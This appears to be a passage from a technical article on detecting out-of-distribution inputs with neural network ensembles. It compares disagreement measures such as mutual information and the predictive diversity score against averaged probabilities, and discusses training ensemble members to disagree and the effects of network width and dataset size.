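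The method needs no OOD examples. It improved detection in most tests, but reduced classification accuracy by 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on the ImageNet classes. It also did worse than ordinary training when CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution data and house numbers were the OOD inputs.

An engineer who uses disagreement should probably measure it with mutual information. Besides the CIFAR-10 results mentioned earlier, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* reports tests with dropout networks. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the AUROCs were 0.876 for mutual information, 0.753 for a measure based on squared error and 0.721 for one based on the members' chosen classes. With ImageNet-O, they were 0.711, 0.688 and 0.550. None of these results includes average entropy, so they only help in choosing between measures of disagreement.

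### Training members to disagree

Disagreement may work badly because ordinary training gives members no reason to disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, tried to change this without using any OOD data. They started with five copies of a large pretrained image network and trained only the last two layers of each on ImageNet. Training rewarded members for disagreeing about difficult training images:

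1. Compute the ensemble's loss on each image in the batch, and give images with a higher loss more weight.
2. Pick two members at random.
3. Add a penalty for agreement between them, multiplied by the image's weight, to the usual classification loss.

If the two members give probabilities $p$ and $q$ to the class that the first one predicts, the penalty is

$$-\ln\left[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\right].$$

The agreement penalty for a pair of members is 1.71 if both probabilities are 0.9, and 0.20 if one is 0.9 and the other is 0.1. Picking one pair at a time keeps computation low, since an ensemble of 50 members has 1,225 pairs.

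Rubinstein and colleagues also introduced a new measure of disagreement, the predictive diversity score. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

$$\sum_c \max_k p_{k,c}.$$

When every member is certain, this score equals the number of different classes they predict. Two members that assign a class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 1.8, and two that both assign it 0.5 score 1.0, the lowest possible value.

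They compared this score with the highest averaged class probability. The OOD data were lightly and heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs and two collections of photographs from new classes, iNaturalist and OpenImages. These are the AUROCs:

| Training | Score | Light corruption | Heavy corruption | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | Average | 0.619 | 0.835 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
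| Different seeds | Disagreement | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.592 | 0.589 |
| Different settings | Average | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| Different settings | Disagreement | 0.643 | 0.849 | 0.926 | 0.889 |
| Trained to disagree | Average | 0.641 | 0.845 | 0.960 | 0.915 |
| Trained to disagree | Disagreement | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

Disagreement was far worse than the average for members that differed only in their seeds, partly because the members in that experiment shared all but two layers. Varying training settings such as the learning rate made disagreement nearly as good as the average on corrupted photographs. Disagreement was clearly better than the average only when members were trained to disagree.

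The members of the successful ensembles had learned to agree on most familiar images and disagree on most unfamiliar ones, which is the condition Țifrea and colleagues had designed their method around. In the ensemble for detecting new classes, the five members predicted an average of 1.36 different classes for a familiar photograph, 4.68 for one from iNaturalist and 4.11 for one from OpenImages.

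However, these results are probably too optimistic, because Rubinstein and colleagues report the ensembles that performed best on the OOD test sets. An engineer without OOD examples could not select ensembles this way. The improvement over the best average in the table was also small for new classes, at 0.008 for iNaturalist and 0.018 for OpenImages.

The disagreement also reduced accuracy. The ensemble for new classes classified 82.9% of familiar photographs correctly, compared with 85.5% for the ensemble with different seeds. The ensemble for corrupted photographs classified only 1.0% correctly, because its members disagreed on almost every image. It could still detect corruption because they disagreed slightly more on corrupted photographs. An engineer could use such an ensemble only as a detector, alongside an ordinary classifier.

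An older method called Agree to Disagree did almost as well on new classes with little loss of accuracy. It penalises agreement on separate unlabelled images that differ from the training data. With disagreement as the score, it reached 0.971 on iNaturalist and 0.939 on OpenImages, and its accuracy was 85.2%. It may be the better option if suitable unlabelled images are available.

### Large networks and large datasets

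Disagreement may also become harder to measure as networks grow. Kirsch first demonstrated the problem with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. The total mutual information splits into disagreement between the groups and disagreement within them:

$$I_{\text{total}} = I_{\text{between groups}} + I_{\text{within groups}}.$$

If four members output 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 and are split into two groups with one high and one low output each, both groups average 0.5 and the averages show no disagreement. All 0.368 nats of mutual information are within the groups, so a detector that uses only the group averages misses them. Larger groups make the averages more alike, even if the individual members differ as much as before.

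Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and divided them into groups of one to twelve. As the groups grew, disagreement between them on pictures of house numbers shrank and the AUROC fell slowly. Kirsch argues that this fall, though it looks modest, is large enough to remove mutual information's advantage over simpler scores such as entropy.

A wide network may behave like one of these groups, because it combines the outputs of many internal units. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, widening the hidden layers reduced the mutual information on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing rose slightly. Less disagreement does not harm detection if the images' ranking stays the same.

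Kirsch looked for hidden disagreement in one of the wide networks by training masks that selected different parts of its weights, producing ten smaller networks. These disagreed nearly as much as separately trained networks, but their ensemble entropy was less effective for detecting unfamiliar images than the wide network's own entropy. Kirsch regards the idea that wide networks contain ensembles as a hypothesis, and other explanations are possible.

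More training data can also reduce disagreement. Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is therefore the wrong quantity for OOD detection. With unlimited in-distribution data, the uncertainty in a Bayesian model's weights disappears and its members stop disagreeing, but OOD inputs still exist. They showed this with a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that used features from a pretrained network. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached the performance of a single model.

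The demonstration used a linear final layer, whose weights a large dataset can determine almost completely. The argument is weaker for more flexible models. If a fault classifier has seen only normal readings and severe faults, even a million more of each would leave many possible boundaries between them. Ensemble members could still disagree about mild faults if training gave them different boundaries.

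Li and colleagues' broader objection also applies to the average, since it measures uncertainty about the known labels. They used scores based on class probabilities to separate OOD photographs from familiar ImageNet photographs to which several labels could apply. The AUROC was only about 0.6, because the networks were uncertain about both. Disagreement might help in this case if the ensemble members share the same uncertainty about the familiar photographs. But the networks were as certain about pictures of striped textures as about familiar photographs, and the scores did no better than chance. If all the members confidently choose the same wrong class for such a picture, neither the average nor the disagreement will show that it is OOD.
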